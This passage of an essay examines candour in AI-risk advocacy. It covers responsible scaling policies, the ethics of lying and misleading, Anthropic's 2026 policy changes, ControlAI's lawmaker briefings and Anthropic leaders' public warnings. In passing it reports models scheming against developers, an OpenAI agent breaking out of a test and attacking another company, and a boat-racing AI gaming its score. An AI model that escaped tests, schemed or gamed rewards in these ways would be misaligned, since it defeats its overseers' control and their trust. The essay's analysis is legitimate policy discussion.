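Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its scaling policy, had made the fullest case for such policies ten days before the essay appeared. Writing as evhub (2023), he argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into the policies. Labs would agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because they would be giving up possible future profits rather than present ones. Governments could then make the policies compulsory, since they are good at dealing with the last 20% of companies once 80% have committed. Eventually, a lab would have to understand the inner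 workings of a model capable of taking over before training anything stronger.

Hubinger said that he empathised with people who wanted an indefinite stop but did not think it was realistic yet. This is close to the reasoning that Leahy and Gabe attacked, but Hubinger gave his in public, so readers could see that he was recommending scaling policies partly because he thought labs and governments would refuse anything stronger.

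Three days after the essay, Karnofsky (2023) went further in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if people built powerful systems soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. The pause would cover more capable models, the chips used to train them and better algorithms, and might last for decades.

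But he worried about what campaigners would get if they asked for this. A ban only on large training runs would let chips and new methods pile up, and progress might be extraordinarily fast once it ended. He thought he would probably welcome an American law against training runs larger than the current ones, if the public broadly supported it, but would oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to overturn. Scaling policies could win over people who thought the risks were small or distant, because they could agree to stop under certain conditions even if they never expected those conditions to arise.

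Leahy and Gabe had invited anyone who wanted a stop to prove them wrong by publicly writing that they did, and Karnofsky more or less did so while continuing to promote scaling policies. This is good evidence that candour and pragmatism can go together. But he was writing for a sympathetic forum, not testifying to a legislature, so it is little evidence of what would follow from being as candid with legislators. He also conceded part of their case by saying that others might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported. One reader, Greg Colbourn, was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky had been since the release of GPT-4, and wondered whether his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, through his wife, had influenced his preference for scaling policies.

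### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly than Leahy and Gabe did. James Edwin Mahon's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on lying and deception gives the traditional definition, under which a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it is true. Somebody who stays silent makes no statement, and somebody who carefully chooses which true things to say believes each of them, so neither is lying, even if their listeners end up badly wrong.

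She may still be misleading them by omission, or she may only be withholding, which means not offering information that would help them.

Misleading someone is not necessarily better than lying to them. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul imagines a man who cooks with peanut oil to kill a guest with a severe allergy. When she asks whether he has put peanuts in the food, he truthfully says he has not. It would be absurd to think slightly better of him for avoiding a lie. Saul concludes that misleading is usually about as bad as lying, with exceptions such as a courtroom, where people expect each other to choose words carefully. So Leahy and Gabe stretched the word "lying", but many of those who objected to it could not excuse themselves merely by saying that everything they had said was true.

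Their definition is also too broad. One LessWrong commenter took iron supplements once a week and rarely mentioned it, which predictably left people with a false belief about the commenter's life, but nobody would call that deceit. The commenter cited the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to tell them what is relevant to the conversation. Silence misleads when a listener reasonably expects that she would have been told if something were true.

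Imagine a lab employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and would stop every lab today if she could, but thinks a scaling policy is the most anyone will get. She might make any of these statements:

- **"Our policy requires stronger security before we release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon."** She says this in a talk on computer security. It is true, and nobody in the room takes it for her verdict on whether AI development should continue. She is withholding her view and does nothing wrong.
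- **"A scaling policy is a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing."** She says this to a politician's adviser. The words are defensible, but he will probably conclude that she thinks a moratorium goes too far. If she can see that coming, she is misleading him.
- **"No, I wouldn't stop it. We can manage the risk as we go."** She says this when a senator asks what she would do if the decision were hers. She believes the opposite, so she is lying.

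ARC called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground," and the commenters argued over the phrase. One said it does not imply that nothing better exists, then softened this to say it does not strongly imply that. The imagined employee could remove the doubt by adding that she would rather everyone stopped but does not expect them to.

A real exchange in the Senate is harder to classify. In March 2023 Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank, how much risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know and that the question was really difficult, then recommended outside tests and closer tracking of computing power. One commenter, who believed Matheny was more worried than this, thought the answer misrepresented his views. Another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The second commenter seems right, since a person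 can be very worried and still not know. But a witness who doesn't know whether the risk is 5% or 50% can say so, and a senator would learn much more from that than from "I don't know".

Thomas Carson argues in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. For example, an accountant who notices that a client is about to go bankrupt can't defend her silence by saying that the client never asked.

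On this view, a lab employee has a duty to share her opinion of AI risk with anyone who relies on her to judge it, if her opinion would probably change what that person does. She has no duty to announce it to strangers. The obvious case is a lawmaker who consults her about whether to regulate AI, and another is a job candidate who asks whether her team's work will be enough. The duty is stronger if she or her employer helped create a false impression that the listener holds, and weaker if the listener can easily learn the same thing elsewhere. A duty of confidentiality might stop her from describing an unreleased model, but it would rarely stop her from saying how worried she is.

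The commenter who had talked to policy staff described a common borderline case. Many of the staff argued for regulation by citing the danger that AI would help someone make a biological weapon. They believed in that danger, but the commenter guessed that most were more afraid of AI taking over and thought this sounded too strange to mention. The commenter did not count this as lying, but it was still concerning because officials who could have acted might never hear a serious warning from the people best placed to give one.

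By the standard above, advisers like these should have mentioned their larger fear, at least briefly. A law written to stop bioweapons might do nothing about an AI that escapes human control, and the official would not know to ask about that risk. The advisers might answer that nobody would listen to them afterwards. Readers can check this prediction against how lawmakers have reacted to blunt briefings.

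### What became of the scaling policies

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic described the ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards in detail and left the later levels mostly blank, to fill in once it knew more.

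Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making the company build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Hubinger had hoped for roughly this sequence, with voluntary commitments first and laws later, although the laws mostly require disclosure and do not make anyone pause.

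Anthropic also adjusted its policy. According to its own record, in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests of its models from three months to six, after running one set of tests three days late. In the same month that it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may well have been, but a lab that can edit its safety standard shortly before it has to meet it is only loosely constrained. At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post noted that Anthropic still had not written its requirements for ASL-4. The reviewer thought that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though compulsory ones might be. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step in his plan.

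On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. It gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
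- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark. The sceptical commenter had predicted almost exactly this argument in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the main change was that Anthropic no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. He reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed the company had broken its word. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

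Whether the original pledge was honest depends on what the people behind it expected in 2023. If they meant to stop even if rivals continued, and later changed their minds, they broke a promise but did not lie. If they always expected to carry on when rivals did, they misled anyone who took the pledge literally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version by an early promoter of scaling policies, says that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation was not a core goal, although many people seemed to assume it was.

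Some readers weren't satisfied. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, in which labs would delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd if this had tacitly meant that they would delay only when others did too. However, the same explanation included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board, so careful readers could have found the difficulty. Promoters who noticed the misunderstanding in 2023 should have corrected it prominently, because it made scaling policies look much more like a pause than they were.

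By late 2026 Anthropic was holding back again, this time at its own discretion. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI, in which case 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

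Leahy and Gabe can fairly say that the supposedly feasible alternative to a pause also proved infeasible. Its supporters had offered a conditional halt as something labs would accept, but the leading example lasted less than two and a half years and never caused a halt before competition undid it. Supporters can answer that they got working safeguards and several laws, while those who demanded a stop got neither a stop nor anything comparable. Nobody knows whether more candour in 2023 would have produced stronger laws. But Anthropic's second reason for dropping the pledge was a lack of political will, and supporters who hid how worried they were can't have helped build that will.

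Version 3.0 is more open than its predecessor in one respect, as it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to manage the risk adequately. In 2023 a commenter had suggested much the same, asking organisations to state what they would ideally like alongside what they were currently pushing for. Anthropic's ideal is still not the one that Leahy and Gabe wanted to hear. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

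## How lawmakers responded to blunt briefings on AI risk

Some people keep quiet about extinction because they expect officials to stop listening. Campaigners in Britain and the United States have tested that expectation, and most found legislators and their staff surprisingly willing to hear about it. Far fewer officials then took action that demanded much of them, and one group found that meetings ended quickly once it raised the idea of a ban or pause.

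### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began contacting British legislators in late 2024. García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she first looked for politicians interested in AI. This was slow, so she also emailed people she had no connection with. She followed up until they answered and asked each for an introduction to a colleague. An MP usually has only three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and many politicians were glad of a 45-minute briefing. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 legislators, about a third each from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

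She avoided opening with the claim that AI might wipe out humanity, because politicians would ask how, and she thought an adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to convince them. Instead she showed them the 2023 statement on extinction and let them read the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some were surprised, even uncomfortable, that the people building the technology had signed it. She then explained what might be worrying the signatories. Engineers train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they don't really understand how the systems work, and in some experiments models have schemed against their developers. At the end she asked the politicians for public support.

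About one in three of the politicians ControlAI briefed agreed to support its statement on AI risk, although people had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

The rate later improved. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI did this with roughly three full-time advisers. An August copy of its web page *Superintelligent AI* still put the British total at "over 125". It also listed more than 30 supporters in Canada and more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries.

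ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so anyone can check them, but accounts of the meetings are harder to verify. lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. García Martínez also warns that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor her idea is stupid, so she counts what they do afterwards and gives little weight to their compliments.

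But signing was not very demanding. Signatories agree that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called preventing extinction a priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician can accept all of that without believing that extinction is likely or wanting anyone to stop developing AI. A signing rate of 48.5% across 160 meetings also gives about 78 signatures, so more than 40 legislators probably signed without hearing the pitch, either by email or before their briefing began. Some of them may have been worried already.

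Some signatories also took up the issue in Parliament. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, told the Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.

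Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. That is about three-quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, though not necessarily the same people. The government refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law.

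The letter wasn't due to ControlAI alone. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) presented the letter as following an Anthropic insider's warning about extinction.

ControlAI's British campaign is good evidence that one can mention extinction to a backbencher without losing access, but much weaker evidence that one can do so with a minister. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI, although the group did brief the prime minister's office. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, because he doesn't have to write the policy or answer for its cost. Ministers and officials do, and a lab's policy staff spend much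 of their time with them.

### Congress, and the difference between a danger and a ban

In May and June 2023 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses how the meetings went. Orpheus, the researcher, had first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought the idea important but confusing, and one fairly prominent person advised against going.

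Most staff had no strong opinion about extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction, and they were eager for someone to explain what a large language model was. Some were already worried about an AI like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But many who seemed sincerely concerned were just glad that somebody else was working on it. About a tenth of offices were thinking seriously about legislation, and Orpheus met perhaps four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help.

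These meetings only partly tested blunt speech. Orpheus mentioned extinction but usually put loss of control in a longer list of threats, and later wished to have emphasised loss of control more. Part of the reason was the culture among AI policy people in Washington. Orpheus found that it discouraged directness to a surprising degree, but accepted that some of these people would lose influence if they were completely direct.

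In 2025, after 406 congressional meetings, an advocacy group in Washington reported that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research with staff tended to bring blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. It guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. But the group talked to staff about catastrophic risk all the time and kept getting meetings. Many staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the case made calmly enough to consider it.

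The accounts are consistent if people lost interest because of the request to stop AI development, rather than the description of the danger. García Martínez asked for regulation, and Orpheus was working on a proposal to license advanced AI. If this explanation is right, an adviser who talked only about bioweapons because she thought an AI takeover would sound too strange was probably too cautious. An adviser who kept quiet about wanting a moratorium had a better reason, at least in Washington before 2026.

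That excuse has since weakened. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and openly tells them that the world should prohibit superintelligence. Connor Leahy leads its American work. In 2023 he accused colleagues who stayed silent for tactical reasons of lying. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

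One senator and one representative are a small part of Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), which used Claude to search members' statements, found in January that awareness of AGI was neither partisan nor widespread. It found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Still, members can now raise the subject without a campaigner present. In April, a House subcommittee roundtable on AI covered chatbots and fake pornography before turning to members' fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Min.

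### Whether blunt warnings work better than mild ones

Nate Soares (2025) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that officials usually respond better to talk of extinction than to something milder. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought that people who treat their own fears as shameful teach their listeners to do the same.

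Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described a process that could start within three years and end with superintelligence wiping everyone out.

The guests had badly misjudged the official, who was already worried. By keeping to uncontroversial points, they told the official nothing useful and might have given the impression that experts were less worried than politicians. The story doesn't show that plain speech persuades anyone, because the official was worried before the conversation began.

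Soares also reported that, of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about the book, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He said that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised it privately had agreed to do so in public. Politicians are apparently reticent too, so it is hard for an adviser to tell from their public remarks how they would take a frank conversation.

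Soares's other main example was SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was wrong, because a slightly less controversial bill might have passed. Soares concluded that the mild version had failed to get the message across. Prominent Republicans were saying that AI regulation would help China or established companies. He also thought it looked suspicious to predict that everyone would die and then ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both views.

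In the comments, one critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against this one surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. That is a reasonable argument for candour, but it will not satisfy a drafter who wants the bill to pass.

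The same critic thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already surprised him in the summer of 2023. Orpheus's meetings that summer support him. But GPT-4 had come out only a few months earlier, so better AI may explain that reaction too.

Mild warnings can fail too. A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, had hoped to recruit people through issues such as copyright and persuade them about extinction risk later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The commenter now thinks PauseAI should put extinction risk first in everything it does.

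### What officials infer from the people who build AI

García Martínez's pitch relies heavily on the authority of people inside the field, and Lord Fairfax quoted the same 2023 statement in his speech. So what lab employees say in public affects what campaigners can credibly tell a politician. When politicians objected that chief executives were hyping AI to attract investors, García Martínez could point to scientists with less to gain, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Her answer would have been weaker if those employees had kept quiet.

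There is less direct evidence that officials take silence as reassurance. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. Someone who believes this has little reason to worry until an insider says the board isn't doing its job.

Officials can also draw conclusions from where AI safety people work. In the comments on his post, Soares suggested that worried people sound unsure because they get caught up in arguments among themselves, such as whether the risk is nearer 25% or 90%. One commenter thought that many AI safety people working at AI companies did much more to obscure how crazy the situation is. The peer Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*,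 that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging that it might be an existential threat. She saw this as a reason to regulate them, but a more sceptical politician could just as easily conclude that the companies don't believe their own warnings.

An employee can prevent that misunderstanding by explaining herself. In Soares's example, she says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that she is trying to build it because she expects to do it better than the next person. Soares thought that choosing to build it was perhaps a bit cowardly, but that making the statement was courageous if it was true.

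The campaigners had much less to lose than a lab employee does. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, so it had little access to lose if a politician thought its advisers were cranks. A lab employee might lose a relationship that took years to build, or bring trouble on her employer, as when a White House adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025. But she could speak on her own authority.

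A politician who accepts that experts are afraid may next ask whether they want to stop. The 2023 statement doesn't settle this, since someone can call preventing extinction a global priority and still want to build AI quickly and carefully. The Washington group also found that most congressional offices support a bill only if they think it can pass, so their staff often asked what other interested parties thought of the group's proposals. The group believed industry testimony could help make a moratorium thinkable, but only if the testimony was sincere. Congressional staff had been sceptical when large technology companies asked for regulation, and most of those companies later reversed their position.

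Campaigners often can't give a clear answer about the experts, and an exchange under Soares's post helps explain why. A commenter observed that many worried people wish AI development would stop but fear that a badly designed halt would do harm, so they tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that continuing with safeguards is better for now, without mentioning the wish. Another participant, speaking for people who put the risk at around 25%, said they could not honestly call for a stop without specifying what kind, and compared such people to Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone and then got something they had not wanted. The participant also admitted to having sometimes failed to mention wanting a stop, and now tries to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

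## Avoiding alarm and hype: Anthropic's leaders from 2024 to 2026

Unlike a campaigner, the head of an AI company is describing what he sells when he promises that AI will cure diseases or warns that it may kill people, so he can easily come across as a salesman or a prophet. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, have both explained in public how they choose what to say.

### Why Amodei said little about AI's benefits

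In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and democracy if everything went right. He first explained why he and Anthropic had rarely talked about this:

- Market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could do a lot to change the risks, so it was more useful to talk about risks.
- A company that talks about the wonders of its technology can look like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the downsides. Amodei also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time promoting one's own business.
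- He disliked hearing AI leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.
- People who discuss radical futures often bring in space exploration or human minds copied into computers, and others then take them less seriously.

The first is a reason to speak up about risk. The others concern how a speaker comes across, and they apply equally to warnings, since someone who predicts the end of the world can also sound like a prophet or a science-fiction fan. But Amodei had decided that people needed hope as well as fear, so he described the benefits at length.

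Anthropic's chief executive was also open about timing. The company had said little about AI's power before 2023, but he now wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might arrive as early as 2026.

### Clark's speech on fear

A year later Clark, a former technology journalist who leads Anthropic's policy work, spoke at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled seeing frightening shapes in his bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature", while others spend huge sums to persuade them that it is only a tool.

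Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems develop goals their makers did not intend. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about an AI trained to play a boat-racing game for points. It learned to score by driving in circles, and it kept crashing and catching fire without finishing the race. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model trying to satisfy a confusing measure of helpfulness. He also saw AI beginning to write parts of the software that trains its successors.

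Clark had held such worries privately for years. He described phoning Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say "I am worried that you continue to be right", and Amodei replying that there was very little time. Clark now thought he should be clear in public. He urged others in the field to be more honest about their feelings, and to tell far more people outside conferences and Washington what worried them.

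His candour had limits. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was, so a listener could not tell whether he would have said 2% or 50%. He also suggested spending a bit less time convincing people of particular dangers, such as bioweapons or self-improving AI, and more time asking what they were anxious about, so that they could then force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health or misaligned AI. This respects voters, but people who have never heard that AI might escape human control are unlikely to ask about it.

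### The case against sounding alarmed

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the risks in about 20,000 words. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and that a competent security official would probably treat it as the most serious threat in a century.

He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. In his account, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using off-putting language and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed and the issue became polarised. By 2025, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although the danger was closer than before.

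This history is hard to check because the backlash might have come anyway. An administration that favoured growth had taken office, and far more money was at stake. Amodei wrote in the same essay that even the simplest safety measures struggle against an industry worth trillions of dollars a year. Blunt warnings also don't always divide people along party lines. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a blunt warning in September 2026, Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported alarm in both parties within about a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. However, the warning was not the only cause, since an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer had already alarmed Washington.

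Speakers also risk their credibility if they predict harm and it doesn't arrive on time. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar who has studied AI since 2017, said that people around him had always claimed AGI was two years away. "It's always two years away from being two years away," he said, as quoted in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. By that June, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, so the forecasters Ding complained about were at least much closer to being right than they had been in 2017.

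How much credibility she should lose depends on what she said. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly. That is about 1% a year, which implies a 95% chance that the first five years will pass without one. Five years without a catastrophe would then be hardly any evidence against her. If she had said 90% within two years, two such years would be strong evidence against her. She therefore has good reason to be careful about dates and certainty, and much less reason to avoid the word "extinction". But listeners may not do this arithmetic, and may remember only that she said AI would kill everyone. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how audiences judge such warnings.

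Warnings can also frighten people without giving them anything to do. In the comments on a blog post about the September statements, one reader was appalled but felt powerless, and asked how individuals could mobilise. Another saw no way out, and a third expected extinction. Amodei had called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, and readers like these probably won't write to their representatives. But this is a reason to add a request to the warning, not to withhold the warning. Clark added one when he told people which data they could demand from companies.

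Some journalists worried that warnings of extinction would distract from other problems. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that people who blindly believe these warnings will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of public conversation after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

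Amodei's warning against doomerism may discourage plain speech, even though he ended the same essay by asking those closest to the technology to "simply tell the truth". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay was good in many respects but objected that the warning attacked anyone who spoke too plainly. Amodei did not name the people he had in mind, so readers can't tell whether he meant only the sensationalists on social media or also sober researchers who want a halt. An Anthropic employee who wanted a halt could reasonably conclude that her chief executive would call her a doomer for saying so.

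### Whether Amodei's proposals matched his warnings

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two but wanted to start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Binding rules would come later, if the evidence supported them. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light disclosure law. Hashim asked why anyone should expect legislators to pass much stricter rules in less than a year.

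Hashim also noticed that Amodei sometimes justified starting small by saying that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules, and sometimes by saying that stronger rules would provoke too much opposition. Hashim thought that switching between what should happen and what can happen let Amodei avoid saying what he actually wanted. Hashim worried that people would dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype, because a person who really expected a catastrophe would ask for more.

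Amodei conceded part of this five months later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that measures such as disclosure laws and limits on chip exports were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted the government to have powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed.

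So he had been asking for what seemed feasible, as supporters of scaling policies had in 2023. He had partly acknowledged this in the January essay by mentioning the likely opposition and the chance that much stronger action would become necessary. But a legislator who read there that disclosure was "the right place to start" would not have learned that Amodei thought it inadequate. Amodei also said that the evidence had changed, above all because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity.

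In January, Amodei had called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were the attack by OpenAI's agents and the fact that AI had sped up its own development since about the summer. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones.

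Because he tied the change to recent events, he seems to have changed his mind rather than finally admitted an old belief, though outsiders can't rule out some of both. He also criticized his industry more harshly, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He presumably meant mainly other companies, since he had written in January that he had always tried to tell the truth.

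Stronger proposals did not satisfy everyone. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) noted Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

### Whether talk of danger is advertising

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it helps them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguished three versions of the charge:

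- Talk of danger is hype, because software clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business.
- It distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism.
- It serves regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. If AI is very dangerous, governments may trust only a few big firms to build it.

The circumstances make suspicion reasonable. Amodei issued his January warning, in the words of Quartz, "from a podium built out of venture capital", and the September warnings came shortly before Anthropic's expected share offering. Sam Altman's record gives even more reason for suspicion. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was rich and famous, he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that did not mention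 extinction. He may have used fear to raise money and then dropped it, but he would also behave this way if talk of extinction were bad for business because investors and lawyers disliked it.

Alexander replied that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The RAI UK survey's much lower figure counted only people's greatest worry. Alexander also showed that Amodei's fears predate Anthropic. In October 2013, when Amodei was not working in technology, he joined a long debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that AI developers might neglect safety in an arms race.

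Nvidia's behaviour also counts against the hype theory. The company sells most of the chips that train large AI models, so it would gain greatly if fear of AI increased demand for it, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, plays down the danger.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they hardly burden small start-ups. But the mandatory tests Amodei proposed in June would apply to any model above a certain amount of computing power, and an ambitious newcomer could build one. Two readers of the same blog post disagreed about how much such rules would matter. One thought the cost of computing already kept almost everyone out, while the other answered that a start-up can buy chips but would struggle to build a specialised legal department.

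Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude, but Anthropic may still benefit from them, and marketing may still affect which fears the company emphasises. Hashim's complaint matters here because listeners can't read motives, but they can look at what someone risks by giving a warning. A chief executive risks little by predicting disaster and asking for disclosure rules, and much more by asking for the government to have the power to block his own products.

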